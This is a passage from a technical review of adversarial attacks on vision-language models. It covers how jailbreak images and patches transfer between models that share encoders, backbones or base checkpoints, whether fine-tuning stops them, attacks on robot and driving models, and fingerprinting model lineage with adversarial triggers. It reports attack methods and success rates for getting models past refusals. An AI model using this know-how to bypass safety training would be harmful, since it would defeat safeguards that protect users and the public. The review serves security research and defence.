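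Their comparison of attacks may not contradict this, although an ordinary attack succeeded on 26% to 84% of requests, depending on the target and the collection of requests. The published query counts suggest that each request got up to 100 attempts and counted as a success if any one of them worked. For example, a success rate of 61% goes with an average of 45 queries, which makes sense if each of the 39% of failures used up 100. With that many attempts, a model that only occasionally complies by chance could score quite high, and the comparison has no row for an unaltered image to check this against.

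Lin and colleagues' method raised the rates for the three VLMs built like LLaVA by 0.5 to 11 percentage points. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports that earlier images overfit to one surrogate, but makes the stronger claim that its own transfer well both to other models and to new requests. Schaeffer and colleagues had said that they did not claim transferable attacks were impossible, and that optimizing the images differently might have changed their results. So their findings show that shared parts do little to help a standard attack, but don't guarantee that unrelated VLMs are safe from each other's jailbreak images.

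### Does a shared language backbone help?

In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, sharing a language backbone helped jailbreak images transfer no more than sharing a vision encoder did, even though the backbone could matter more for jailbreaks because it determines whether a model refuses. However, matching backbones were less alike than matching encoders. The encoders were frozen, but each VLM's training changed its backbone, so two models "with Vicuna" started from the same language weights and ended with different ones.

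The one-stage and two-stage models were near-copies with the same encoder and starting backbone, yet no jailbreak images transferred between them. Sharing both parts is therefore not enough to make jailbreak images transfer.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* reports different results for text attacks on Prismatic VLMs. A single text jailbreak's success rate could range from 0% to 100%, depending on the target. Transfer seemed stronger to models with the same language backbone as the attacked pair, though the researchers describe only some indication of this. Sharing a vision encoder made little or no visible difference, as expected, since the models received no images.

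Moderate changes to the backbone don't by themselves stop an attack either, since soft prompts transferred among the same paper's 13 related Llama 3 models. But two backbones receive the same vectors from an uploaded image only if their projectors behave alike.

Niu and colleagues converted the vectors that a jailbreak image sent into the Llama 2 backbone of a VLM into text, then tried the text on Llama 2 alone. The attack succeeded on about 30% of new requests with one text and on 93% when they could try 20. Two older text attacks scored 0% in the same test, so Llama 2 was not complying with every request. At least part of what the image exploited was therefore a weakness of the language model itself, since the attack still worked without the encoder and projector. But the researchers had used this same backbone to make the image, and they delivered the result as text, so the experiment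 doesn't show that the image would work on another VLM built on Llama 2.

In their transfer table, adding a Llama 2 surrogate raised the rates by 6 and 7 points for the two targets with Llama 2 backbones, and by 1 point for each of the other two. This weakly suggests that a shared backbone helps transfer, but with 100 requests per target, the difference could easily be chance.

Lin and colleagues' figures, if anything, suggest the opposite. The table shows how often the ordinary attack succeeded on three collections of harmful requests. It assumes that LLaVA-1.5 was the surrogate, as in the rest of their analysis. The shared parts are again based on generally accepted accounts.

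| Target | Shared with LLaVA-1.5 | MaliciousInstruct | AdvBench | HADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral) | Encoder family | 61% | 35% | 70% |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna) | Backbone name | 84% | 26% | 49% |
| Idefics3 | Neither | 53% | 30% | 63% |

InstructBLIP ranks first on one collection and last on the other two, behind a model that shares neither part. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 both use a language model called Vicuna, but InstructBLIP's is an earlier version built on the first Llama, while LLaVA-1.5's is built on Llama 2. The two backbones therefore don't descend from the same released weights.

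## Fine-tuned models attacked through the checkpoint they came from

Many companies build their own VLM by fine-tuning a public one on private data. They can keep the new weights secret, but an attacker can still make adversarial images on the public base model and try them on the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model's encoder, projector and backbone all started from weights that the attacker has. The main question is how much fine-tuning it takes to make the attack fail, and in which of these parts.

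### The same problem in image classifiers

Researchers worried about attacks through the checkpoint a model was fine-tuned from well before VLMs. A paper at the 2018 USENIX Security conference described practical attacks on transfer learning, in which a trained network is adapted to a new task. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) reports that adversarial images transferred better between image classifiers linked by fine-tuning than between classifiers trained independently. *Headless Horseman* (2020) advised against using public pre-trained networks for sensitive applications without precautions. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) reports a similar pattern in text models, with weaknesses carrying over from one model to the next at an average rate of 78.57%.

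*Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared different kinds of fine-tuning. The team took vision transformers pre-trained in three ways and adapted each to ten new classification tasks. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, while LoRA and AdaptFormer keep the original weights and train small additions to the network. The team then ran embedding-disrupting attacks on the public networks, with a budget of 10/255, and tested the resulting images on the fine-tuned classifiers. The table shows average error rates. DTA is the team's own attack. NRDM and PAP are older, and PAP adds the same pattern to every picture.

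| Attack on the public network | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTA | 93.1% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| NRDM | 82.5% | 85.8% | 92.5% |
| PAP | 50.7% | 63.2% | 66.5% |

These rates include mistakes on clean images, and a classifier that guesses at random among ten categories is wrong 90% of the time. Even so, full fine-tuning did little to stop the best attack.

Full fine-tuning protected one network much better than LoRA or AdaptFormer did. The network was pre-trained with DINO, which learns from images without labels, and then adapted to read house numbers. Its error rate under DTA was 37% after full fine-tuning, 78% after LoRA and 90% after AdaptFormer. Under PAP, the rates were 5%, 87% and 85%. House numbers look little like the photographs used in pre-training, so full fine-tuning may have had to change the network more. But the other two networks, fully fine-tuned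 on the same task, still had error rates of 84% and 90% under DTA, so an unusual task doesn't reliably protect a model.

### Four ways to fine-tune Qwen2-VL

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with jailbreak images in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*. They made the images on the versions of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL with about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on 3,927 examples of careful reasoning about unsafe requests. They always trained the language backbone, and froze or trained the projector and the vision encoder independently, which gives four set-ups. The next table shows how often an ordinary attack image succeeded on the 7B model across 520 harmful requests.

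| Budget | Base model | Backbone trained | Backbone and projector | Backbone and encoder | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 84.7% | 41.2% | 42.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 32/255 | 96.9% | 53.5% | 52.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 97.2% | 70.8% | 65.3% | 0% | 0% |
| No limit | 98.8% | 43.1% | 46.3% | 0% | 0% |

At 16/255, the attack kept about half of its success rate when the encoder stayed frozen during fine-tuning. For the 2B model, the rate fell from 80.2% to 30.1% and 23.7% with a frozen encoder. When the encoder was trained, all 16 rates across both model sizes and all four budgets were zero.

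Training the projector made almost no difference to transfer. This is some evidence against *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, which attributes failed transfer between VLMs to their projectors. It doesn't refute that explanation, because training on 3,927 examples probably changed the projector only slightly, whereas the projectors of separately developed VLMs have no shared origin.

Wang and colleagues didn't train the encoder while keeping the language backbone frozen, so the zeros show what encoder training does on top of backbone training. They also don't report how much the encoder's weights changed. The same image accompanies every request, so the 520 requests provide less evidence than 520 independent tests would. Some of the published rates aren't multiples of 1/520 but are consistent with an average of three runs, so each rate probably comes from only a few separate images.

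### Steering a model or finding it already weakened

Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model produces "Sure, here is", the words the image was optimized for, and no phrase from a list of refusals. They also report a non-refusal rate, which counts any answer without a refusal. The two rates can differ greatly because fine-tuning often makes a model less likely to refuse, so it may answer a harmful request even without the adversarial image.

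They showed this by training only the language backbone of the 7B model on OmniAlign-V, a collection of 205,000 general questions and answers about images. With no attack, the share of harmful requests the model didn't refuse rose from 0.4% to 45.4%. The next table gives the results with attack images.

| Budget | Steered, base | Not refused, base | Steered, fine-tuned | Not refused, fine-tuned |
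|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 84.7% | 96.8% | 3.5% | 91.0% |
| 32/255 | 96.9% | 99.1% | 29.6% | 88.8% |
| 64/255 | 97.2% | 99.9% | 35.4% | 90.3% |
| No limit | 98.8% | 99.0% | 13.7% | 75.8% |

At 16/255, counting every non-refusal as a success would give a transfer rate of 91%. By the stricter measure, the image steered the model 3.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent successes come from the model's weakened safety training.

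That explains only about half of the 91%. The fine-tuned model didn't refuse 45.4% of requests with no attack, and this rate was 46 points higher with the attack image. The image may have kept some power to suppress refusals after losing its power to produce the chosen words, or any strange picture might have reduced refusals. Testing random noise in place of the attack image would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper gives no such result. An answer that ignores the request and describes the picture would also count as a non-refusal.

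The encoder was frozen in this experiment, but the image still did far worse than the 41% it reached after safety training with the same parts frozen. As in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, freezing the encoder wasn't enough to keep a jailbreak image working. The general collection has about 52 times as many examples as the safety set, so if the training runs were otherwise alike, training on it probably changed the backbone more.

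The zeros in the safety experiment don't seem to come from the strict measure alone. Safety training could have stopped the models from opening with "Sure, here is", but the models with frozen encoders had the same training and still said it more than 40% of the time at 16/255. The images also no longer had their intended effect in a separate test that doesn't depend on the phrase. Wang and colleagues gave the fully fine-tuned 7B model 1,225 text openings chosen to provoke toxic continuations. An automatic classifier found at least one kind of toxicity in 15.1% of continuations without an attack, 11.1% with the 16/255 image and 8.2% with the unlimited one.

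Wang and colleagues also developed a method for this setting that does transfer to all four kinds of fine-tuned model, but it alters the text prompt as well as the image, and they report poor transfer to Qwen2.5-VL and to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The zeros therefore apply to ordinary attack images and aren't a limit on what an attacker with the base model can do. (People who want to identify a model's descendants also make images specifically to survive fine-tuning.)

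### Why disrupting attacks last longer

After full fine-tuning, Zheng and colleagues' attack still caused an average error rate of 93%, while the ordinary jailbreak images had a success rate of zero. The two studies used different models, tasks and budgets, but the attacks' different goals probably explain much of the gap.

Write $f$ for the base encoder and $f'$ for the fine-tuned one. Suppose the attack moves the image's embedding by a distance $D$ in the base encoder, and fine-tuning moves the embedding of any given picture, clean or altered, by at most $\eta$. The attack must then still move the embedding in the fine-tuned encoder by at least

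$$\lVert f'(I+\delta) - f'(I) \rVert \;\ge\; D - 2\eta$$

Fine-tuning therefore cannot completely cancel the displacement unless it moves embeddings at least half as far as the attack does, and a disrupting attack makes $D$ as large as possible.

A jailbreak image works only if its embedding lands in a region where the language backbone will output particular words. If that region is small, fine-tuning can push the embedding out of it while $D$ hardly changes. Training the backbone can also move or shrink the region, even if the encoder stays frozen. Lin and colleagues found that jailbreak images failed after very small changes to LLaVA-1.5's weights, which suggests that these regions can be small. However, nobody has published $D$ and $\eta$ for the Qwen2-VL models, and fine-tuning might move the embeddings of attack images much further than those of ordinary images. An embedding-disrupting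 attack on the same fine-tuned models would be a good check.

### CLIP as the public parent

In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested a disrupting attack on more than 20 systems that other researchers had built with CLIP. Like VEAttack, the attack turns patch vectors away from their original directions, and it does so at every layer of a public CLIP encoder. They made one set of images on CLIP ViT-B/16 and another on a CLIP with a convolutional design, ConvNeXt-L, both with a budget of 8/255.

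The systems label every pixel (segmentation), draw boxes around objects (detection), write captions, or answer questions. The table gives examples from each task, and lower scores mean more damage. Scores are comparable only within a row because each task has its own measure.

| System and task | Listed encoder | Clean | Images made on ViT-B/16 | Images made on ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN, segmentation | ViT-B | 54.1 | 6.1 | 30.8 |
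| CAT-Seg, segmentation | ViT-B | 57.4 | 6.6 | 25.2 |
| FC-CLIP, segmentation | ConvNeXt-L | 57.0 | 24.8 | 0.9 |
| SED, segmentation | ConvNeXt-L | 60.9 | 26.1 | 10.4 |
| Detic, detection | ViT-B/16 | 51.1 | 20.1 | 15.4 |
| OpenFlamingo, captions | ViT-L/14 | 87.3 | 45.3 | 63.5 |
| LLaVA, captions | ViT-L/14 | 106.9 | 57.0 | 84.7 |
| OpenFlamingo, questions | ViT-L/14 | 31.9 | 20.8 | 26.6 |
| LLaVA, questions | ViT-L/14 | 54.1 | 37.6 | 50.2 |

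An attacker with only the public encoder did about as well as one with the whole system. When Hu and colleagues attacked SAN directly by maximizing its training loss, its score fell to 7.1, slightly less than the drop to 6.1 when they used public CLIP. The images made on SAN also transferred poorly, lowering LLaVA's caption score only from 106.9 to 100.7.

The four segmentation systems in the table allow a rough comparison of frozen and trained encoders. By most accounts, SAN and FC-CLIP keep CLIP's image encoder frozen, while CAT-Seg and SED train at least part of theirs. When attacked with images made on the matching type of encoder, SAN kept 11% of its clean score and CAT-Seg 12%, while FC-CLIP kept 2% and SED 17%. Training the encoder seems to have given CAT-Seg no protection and SED only a little. The systems also differ in other ways, so these aren't controlled comparisons, but neither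 trained system showed the complete loss of transfer seen in Qwen2-VL.

The same four systems lost between 43% and 57% of their scores to images made on the other type of CLIP. OpenAI never released a ConvNeXt version of CLIP, so the ConvNeXt encoder is presumably an OpenCLIP one, trained separately on other data. If so, the attacks did serious damage even across encoder families, although images made on a matching encoder did much more. Two other segmentation systems, ZSSeg and ZegFormer, were slightly more vulnerable to the ConvNeXt images than to those from the ViT-B encoder that Hu and colleagues list for them.

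Calling the captioning and question-answering systems "downstream" can mislead, because their encoders differ in size or type from both surrogates and so don't descend from either surrogate's weights. Images made on ViT-B/16 still cut the caption scores of LLaVA and OpenFlamingo by almost half. Their question-answering accuracy fell less, by 30% and 35%. Hu and colleagues suggest that such models can often guess an answer from the wording of the question.

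In the detection tests, the best attack left the six detectors with an average of 29% of their clean score on kinds of object they had trained on and 14% on other kinds. Oddly, attack images made using ConvNeXt did more damage to all six than those made using ViT-B/16, even though five of the detectors are listed as having a ViT-B/16 encoder. A possible reason is that, by most accounts, several of them process the picture with a separate convolutional network and use CLIP mainly for its text embeddings or as a teacher during training. If so, those detectors descend from CLIP only loosely, and the damage to them is evidence of transfer between separately trained networks.

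### Robots controlled by fine-tuned VLMs

Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, take a camera image and an instruction and output a robot's movements. Developers usually make them by fine-tuning a public VLM. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, attacked three VLAs using only the VLMs from which those models were fine-tuned. They optimized a square patch that covers 5% of the camera image and placed it at random positions. Pixels inside the patch can take any value, so the attack isn't comparable with one that limits each pixel's change to 8/255. They tried to lower the robot's success rate over 40 simulated tasks.

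OpenVLA and UniVLA both descend from Prismatic-7B. Without a patch, OpenVLA completed 68.8% of its tasks and UniVLA 93.1%. The strongest patches made on Prismatic-7B with images from the same simulator lowered these rates to 33.2% and 46.0%. But a patch of random noise lowered them to 49.0% and 67.6%, so more than half of the drop came from having any patch in view. Patches made with real-world robot images worked about as well as those made with simulator images, so the attacker didn't need pictures of the target's own tasks.

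By most accounts, OpenVLA's developers trained the vision encoder along with the rest of the model. If so, the attack survived the same kind of training that stopped the Qwen2-VL jailbreaks. The strongest patch mainly disrupts the vectors that the projector sends to the language backbone, and the attack only has to make the robot fail. This fits the idea that attacks that disrupt a model's output survive fine-tuning better than attacks that steer it toward a specific one.

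Pang and colleagues then made patches for OpenVLA on two other VLMs. The last column gives the extra damage compared with random noise.

| Patch made on | Shared with OpenVLA | OpenVLA's success | Extra damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic-7B | Direct ancestor | 33.2% | 15.8 points |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Llama 2 ancestry of the backbone | 43.8% | 5.2 points |
| PaliGemma | Part of the encoder's ancestry | 48.7% | 0.3 points |

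They conclude that a common language backbone isn't enough for strong transfer, which the LLaVA result supports. They describe PaliGemma as having a different visual backbone, but its encoder started from SigLIP, which OpenVLA combines with DINOv2. Partly shared encoder ancestry thus gave the attacker no measurable advantage. This is weak evidence against transfer within encoder families, because PaliGemma's developers had trained its encoder further and DINOv2 gives OpenVLA a second set of image features. Prismatic models with OpenVLA's exact pair of encoders and a different language backbone would be better surrogates for testing such transfer.

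The attack failed on the third VLA, π0.5, which descends from PaliGemma. The model completed 96.6% of its tasks without a patch, 94.6% with random noise, and between 92.2% and 93.9% with patches made on PaliGemma. Pang and colleagues give two reasons: π0.5's developers changed a large share of PaliGemma's weights, and the model refines its movements over many steps, which could smooth out errors. They don't test the two separately, and they don't attack π0.5 directly, so it may resist patches of any origin. The most damaging patch they tried on it lowered success to 82.9%. That patch was made on OpenVLA, a VLA with a different ancestor, and was optimized to disrupt the robot's actions.

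*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes adversarial patches that transfer from a public VLA to versions fine-tuned for tasks the attacker has never seen. In the encoder's output, the features at the patch's location resembled those of a robot.

Retraining the encoder can help if the training is designed as a defense. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) replaced OpenVLA's encoder with one fine-tuned on attack images, which reduced the failure rate by 19.1% under one older patch attack and by 36.0% under another. These results don't show how much protection a developer gets from ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't use attack images.

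### Driving and medical models

Work on driving and medical VLMs hasn't yet directly tested whether attacks made on a parent checkpoint transfer to the models fine-tuned from it. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) put patches on simulated roadside advertisements and tested them on three driving models. Patches made for one model kept 73% to 91% of their success when used on another. They made all the patches on the driving models themselves, not on the public VLMs or encoders those models are built on.

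They report stronger transfer between Dolphins and LeapVAD, the two models with CLIP-based encoders. However, they list Dolphins with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and LeapVAD with Qwen-VL, whose encoder started from OpenCLIP, so the two encoders belong to separate families. They also describe the third model, OmniDrive, as partly isolated by its EVA-CLIP encoder, but its vulnerability score of 0.81 is close to Dolphins' 0.82.

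*When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adversarial images made on four CLIP encoders led medical models to a wrong but plausible diagnosis. At 16/255, the attack scored 0.68 on a biomedical version of Llama and 0.39 on MedVLM-R1, compared with 0.75 on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL. The paper doesn't include the models that the two medical models were fine-tuned from, so we can't tell whether medical fine-tuning made them harder to attack. By most accounts, MedVLM-R1 came from the 2B version of Qwen2-VL, the smaller of the two models in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so it would be easy to test MedVLM-R1 with images made on its actual base.

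## Adversarial images as a test of a model's descent

If lineage affects how well adversarial images transfer, those images can help test whether one model descends from another. Suppose a company suspects that a rival's commercial VLM is really its own open model, fine-tuned and renamed. It can't inspect the rival's weights, but it can send images to the rival's model. If an adversarial image made on the company's model also works on the rival's, that points to common descent, as long as the image doesn't work on unrelated models as well. Researchers who build such tests therefore have to check how often the tests wrongly identify an independent model as related.

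### Images that fool copies but not strangers

Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, developed the idea for image classifiers. They call an adversarial image conferrable if it causes the same mistake in a source model and its copies, but not in models that others trained independently for the same task. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $t$, the score is

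$$\text{Confer}(x,t) = T_C(x,t)\,\big(1 - T_I(x,t)\big)$$

where $T_C$ is the share of copies that answer $t$, and $T_I$ is the share of independent models that do. The score is 1 if every copy and no independent model makes the mistake. It is 0 if no copy makes it, or if every independent model does.

To find such images, the researchers trained 18 copies of the source model and 18 independent models on CIFAR-10's ten categories. The copies started from scratch and learned from the source model's labels, so they imitate its behavior but have none of its weights. The researchers then adjusted each image to raise its score on these 36 models and kept those that scored at least 0.95.

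On new models, images made with the smallest perturbation budget (0.01, or about 2.5/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1) caused the intended mistake 85% of the time in copies and 42% in independent models. At the largest budget, 0.15, the rates were 98% and 75%. Larger changes made the images transfer better to both groups, so transfer was weaker evidence of descent.

The gap was still wide enough to tell the two groups apart. In a final test with 100 images, every copy scored higher than every independent model, while an earlier method did little better than chance. But the test covered only ten unseen models.

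Lukas and colleagues give two likely causes for the high rate among independent models. Many of the images make a model mistake a cat for a dog or a car for a truck, errors that any classifier might make. Models trained on the same pictures also tend to share weaknesses, and independent models trained on different pictures matched much less often. A second experiment, with 100 ImageNet categories, gave match rates of 76% to 100% for copies and 34% to 61% for independent models.

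Fine-tuning and moderate pruning (deleting small weights) didn't remove the signal in copies, but adversarial training did. At a budget of 0.025, copies trained that way matched only 15% of the time, while independent models matched more than half the time. A real copy would therefore score as less related than an independent model. Adversarial images made on CLIP likewise barely affected its robust descendants, TeCoA and FARE.

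### Trigger images that survive fine-tuning

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking the Copyright of Large Vision-Language Models through Parameter Learning Adversarial Images*, applied the idea to VLMs. Each trigger in their test combines a slightly altered photograph with a fixed question and an answer that no model would normally give. In one trigger, the prompt is "Detecting copyright" and the target answer is "ICLR Conference". A model matches if it gives that answer or an equivalent one.

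This is an output-optimized attack, and such images often stop working once someone fine-tunes the model. To make them last, the researchers let the model resist while they compute the image:

$$\min_{|\delta| \le \epsilon}\ \max_{\theta'}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F_{\theta'}(I+\delta,\, q),\, a\big)$$

Here $F_{\theta'}$ is a temporary copy of the VLM with weights $\theta'$, $q$ is the question and $a$ is the chosen answer. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when that answer is likely. Each step changes the image to make the answer more likely and changes the copy's weights to make it less likely, while the published model stays the same. An image that still succeeds as the weights change is more likely to work after real fine-tuning. The method is called Parameter Learning Attack (PLA).

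One test used 1,000 triggers made on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The model was then fine-tuned on six datasets, including questions about paintings, mathematics and molecules. On average, the triggers matched 55% of the time after LoRA fine-tuning and 52% after full fine-tuning, compared with 3% and 2% for ordinary attack images. Triggers made by adding random noise to the model's weights, instead of letting the model resist, matched 22% and 16% of the time.

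"Full" fine-tuning usually left the vision encoder frozen in these experiments. In one check on the molecule data, training the encoder as well lowered the match rate only from 58% to 53%. So encoder training doesn't always remove the weakness an adversarial image exploits, although it reduced the success of ordinary jailbreak images on Qwen2-VL to zero.

A match rate of about 50% is enough in practice because the owner can send many triggers. The lowest average rate for any of the fully fine-tuned models was 36%. If triggers succeeded independently at that rate, ten of them would produce at least one match 99% of the time. (They probably tend to fail together, so the owner would need more.)

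None of the triggers matched on MiniGPT-4, Qwen2-VL, InternVL2, LLaVA-NeXT or InstructBLIP, five VLMs that Wang and colleagues class as unrelated. Unlike the method for classifiers, PLA does nothing to prevent matches on independent models. It probably doesn't need to, because images optimized for a particular output rarely transfer between separately trained VLMs. This hinders attackers, but it helps keep the test from flagging unrelated models. A model is also much less likely to produce an odd phrase by accident than to pick a particular label out of ten.

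### Two retests from 2026

*SIF* (Zhao, Lou and Zheng, 2026) and *Echoes of Ownership* (Xia, Ma and colleagues, 2026) both retested PLA and proposed replacements. The SIF method leads the model to describe the picture sensibly while favoring words from a secret half of its vocabulary. The owner can detect this preference by counting those words. AGDI, the method in *Echoes of Ownership*, adds a term to PLA that pulls the image's CLIP embedding toward that of the chosen answer.

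All three studies fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on four of the same datasets. The next table averages their match rates over those four.

| Study | Fine-tuning | Ordinary image | PLA | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | LoRA | 3% | 51% | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Full | 2% | 49% | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | Full | 4% | 35% | 57% (SIF) |
| Xia and colleagues | LoRA | 19% | 36% | 52% (AGDI) |

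PLA did worse in both retests than in the original paper, but still far better than ordinary attack images. On descendants of Qwen2-VL, the ordinary images matched between 1% and 3% of the time in the original study and between 15% and 48% in Xia and colleagues' study. Both teams used the same question-answer pairs, budget and number of optimization steps, so the cause of the difference is unclear. How much ordinary attack images reveal about a model's lineage therefore remains unsettled.

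AGDI's embedding term is the part most relevant to encoder families. Used alone, it produced matches only 0% to 4% of the time. This is weak evidence about embedding attacks in general, because an image that the encoder places near "ICLR Conference" might lead a VLM to describe a conference without giving the required answer. Adding the term to PLA raised match rates by 12 to 24 points on LLaVA's descendants and by 3 to 9 points on Qwen2-VL's. Xia and colleagues attribute the gain to a CLIP-like part of the VLM that stays fairly stable during fine-tuning. Their explanation fits the results, but they don't measure the stability directly.

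### Why a missing match proves little

A descendant can fail these tests after further training or when its weights are stored at lower precision. Zhao and colleagues got no matches with PLA on LlavaMix, a public fine-tuned version of LLaVA-1.5, while SIF matched 31% of the time. They attribute PLA's failure to LlavaMix's training on a large general collection of instructions and answers. Storing LLaVA's weights at lower precision also reduced PLA's match rate, to 79% with 8-bit numbers and 40% with 4-bit numbers.

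The operator of the suspect model can also alter the images. In the original paper, noise and blur reduced PLA's match rates but left them at 31% or higher. In the retest, light JPEG compression or shrinking the image to 224 pixels reduced them to zero. These results are hard to reconcile, since the blur should have removed more fine detail than the compression did. SIF's match rate fell to 18% after compression and 23% after shrinking.

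Someone hiding a stolen model could run a small second VLM alongside it and replace any answer that differs greatly from the second model's. This cut PLA's match rate on LLaVA to 7%, because PLA relies on answers unrelated to the image, such as "ICLR Conference" for a photograph of a skier. SIF, whose answers look normal, kept a match rate of 86%.

### When two models only share parts

A fair test of descent shouldn't accuse one developer of copying another just because both downloaded CLIP.

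The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 is a good check because it has the same frozen CLIP encoder as the 7-billion version but its own projector and a different-sized backbone. When Zhao and colleagues sent it PLA triggers made on the smaller model, the match rate was 0.5%, or one trigger in 200. SIF scored zero, but this is weaker evidence because its thresholds are set so that no unrelated model passes, which would guarantee a zero if the 13-billion model was used to set them.

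Sharing an encoder isn't enough to produce a match on this kind of trigger, so a match would suggest that the two models' projectors and backbones also have a common history. A match on an embedding-disrupting image could at most suggest that the suspect model contains CLIP or something similar, because Mei and colleagues' attacks on CLIP worked on VLMs with different backbones. It would be no evidence that the model came from LLaVA.

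How strongly a match suggests descent therefore depends on which independent models the researchers tested. The independent model hardest to distinguish from a descendant of LLaVA-1.5 would be a VLM that another team built from the same CLIP and Vicuna weights. Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer between Prismatic models that shared those two parts and the same initial projector, so some triggers might also match on such a VLM. By most accounts, one version of LLaVA-NeXT starts from the same CLIP and Vicuna weights and reuses LLaVA-1.5's pretrained projector. That version would be a very demanding check, but it could hardly be called unrelated to LLaVA-1.5. Wang and colleagues don't say which version of LLaVA-NeXT they tested.

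Triggers made on LLaVA-1.5 were also tested on only about ten independent models in total across the three studies. If those models were a random sample and none failed the test, the true share that would fail could still be above a quarter at the 95% confidence level. Testing more triggers on the same ten models wouldn't narrow that range.

*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) reports a better measured error rate for a method that does not use adversarial images. The test measures how strongly a model's text tokens attend to the image, so it needs access to the model's internals. Across 154 versions of 19 VLM designs, it identified 96% of modified descendants and wrongly flagged 1% of independent models as descendants.

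Even a false positive rate of about 1% could mislead in a broad search. If one model in 100 is a descendant, testing all 100 should produce about one true match and one false one, so a match alone would have about a 50% chance of being correct. A match is much stronger evidence when the owner already has a reason to suspect a particular model.

Huang and colleagues also compared five pairs of separately trained VLMs with the same or similar language backbones. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, for example, are both built on the Qwen3-8B language model. Most older fingerprinting methods gave nearly all the pairs similarity scores close to 1, as if they were relatives. The new method's scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.65. REEF, which compares internal representations using CKA, also gave low scores, from 0.29 to 0.56, but it was worse at recognizing real descendants. These pairs were chosen for their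 backbones, so they don't show how often a shared encoder would cause the same false matches.

### Accusers who choose their own evidence

All these error rates assume that the owner makes the images honestly. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how a dishonest accuser could submit adversarial images that transfer widely and present the matches as proof of theft. Their false claims succeeded against every scheme of the general type they studied and against Amazon's commercial Rekognition service. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports a similar weakness in three fingerprinting methods. After the attack, independent models looked about as close to the source as models that reused it, or closer.

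A shared encoder would make this kind of fraud easier against VLMs if a scheme accepted any unusual mistake shared by two models. The accuser could make disrupting images using public CLIP, then present the failure of a competitor's CLIP-based model on those images as evidence of descent. Requiring a specific, improbable answer would make this harder, as would having someone else test the images on independent VLMs with the same encoder before accepting them as evidence.

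## Similar training data, architecture and representations as predictors

Two models can make the same mistakes even if no weights were copied between them, and many of Lukas and colleagues' independent classifiers did so. The models probably make the same mistakes because they were trained on similar images, have similar architectures, or learned similar representations.

### Fragile features in the training data

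In an influential 2019 paper, Ilyas and colleagues argued that training images contain faint patterns that help predict the label, though people don't notice them and a small alteration can reverse them. Training a classifier only for accuracy does nothing to discourage it from using these patterns. If two classifiers learn the same ones from the same data, an alteration that reverses them will fool both.

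In their main experiment, they altered pictures so that a trained classifier assigned them to the wrong class, then labeled each picture with that class. The new dataset looked mislabeled to a person, but a new classifier trained on it did much better than chance on ordinary, correctly labeled pictures, so the alterations must have contained useful information about the classes. The architectures that learned best from such pictures also tended to be most easily fooled by adversarial images made using the original network.

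Lukas and colleagues' results fit this account, since their independent classifiers shared far fewer mistakes when trained on different images. But the dataset only determines which fragile features are available, so two networks trained on the same dataset can still learn different ones.

### One dataset, 69 architectures

In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) used attack transfer to measure how similar two networks are. They chose 69 classifiers that had similar accuracy (79% to 83%) and were trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. For each network, they made attack images from 5,000 photographs, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested them on the other networks.

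Let $e_{A\to B}$ be the share of images made on network $A$ that fool network $B$, counting only photographs that both normally classify correctly. The similarity score is

$$\text{SAT}(A,B) = \log\max\left\{\varepsilon_s,\; 100 \times \frac{e_{A\to B}+e_{B\to A}}{2}\right\}$$

where $\varepsilon_s$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm defined when nothing transfers. The highest possible score is log 100, or about 4.6.

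They also trained one convolutional network (ResNet-50) and one vision transformer (ViT-S) many times under different conditions. The percentages in the table are average scores converted back into success rates. The true average rates are probably somewhat higher, because the scores average logarithms.

| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
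| Settings such as learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training method | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |
| Architecture, across all 69 networks | 2.73 (15%) | 2.73 (15%) |

The networks in the top row share no weights, yet about two thirds of the attack images transferred between them. Strong transfer therefore doesn't require a shared lineage, at least among classifiers. Shared training data isn't enough to produce it, since the networks in the bottom row were trained on the same photographs but had different architectures, and the transfer rate was only about 15%.

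Different training methods reduced transfer by more than half, though less than different architectures. The methods included learning without labels and semi-weakly supervised learning. The latter normally uses extra images, so differences in data may explain some of this reduction. The result also suggests that the training objective could matter for vision encoders, which differ in both objectives and data.

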